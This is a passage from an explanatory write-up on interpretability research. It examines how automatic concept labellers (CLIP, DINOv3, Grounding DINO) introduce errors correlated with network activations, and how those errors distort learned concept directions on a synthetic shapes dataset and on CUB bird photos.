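Here δ(x) is the given label minus the true one for image x, fⱼ(x) is the image's j-th activation, and E is the average over images. Labeller A violates the condition because all of A's errors occur where the activations for water are high. Strictly speaking, B violates it too, since a random error can only remove the boat label from an image with a boat or add it to an image without one, so the errors depend on whether the image contains a boat. But this only shrinks the boat direction, without turning it towards water.

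They tested several labellers on Elements, where they knew the true concepts. As before, the last column uses the correct rule for combining concepts into classes. With 36 classes, guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

| Source of the labels | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy, trained classifier | Class accuracy, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
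| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3 | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

The random errors did almost no harm, while the three models' labels led to much worse concepts. The trained classifier's accuracy again did not reflect this. Grounding DINO, which detects objects from text descriptions, often failed to find the shapes, probably because it had learned from natural photos rather than geometric figures on a white background. Its 85% concept accuracy is less impressive than it looks because each image has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so a model that marks most concepts as absent is right about most of them.

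Two results fit the theory less well. The learned directions had a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to 0.05 with the correct ones in all four cases, including the one with random errors, where the concept predictions were nearly perfect. Cosine similarity therefore couldn't distinguish good concepts from bad ones here. The correlation between errors and activations was slightly lower for Grounding DINO (0.142) than for CLIP (0.152) and DINOv3 (0.155). The researchers call Grounding DINO the preferred labeller by this criterion, although its concepts were almost useless with the correct rule. The correlation alone is a poor basis for choosing a labeller, because the number and type of errors also matter.

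The artificial images put all three models at a disadvantage, but the models' errors were also significantly correlated with the network's activations on the CUB bird photos, where the researchers checked 50 concepts against human labels. Measuring the errors or this correlation requires true labels, so an analyst who uses automatic labels would have to label a sample of the images by hand and check whether the mistakes cluster in particular kinds of image, such as photos of water without boats.
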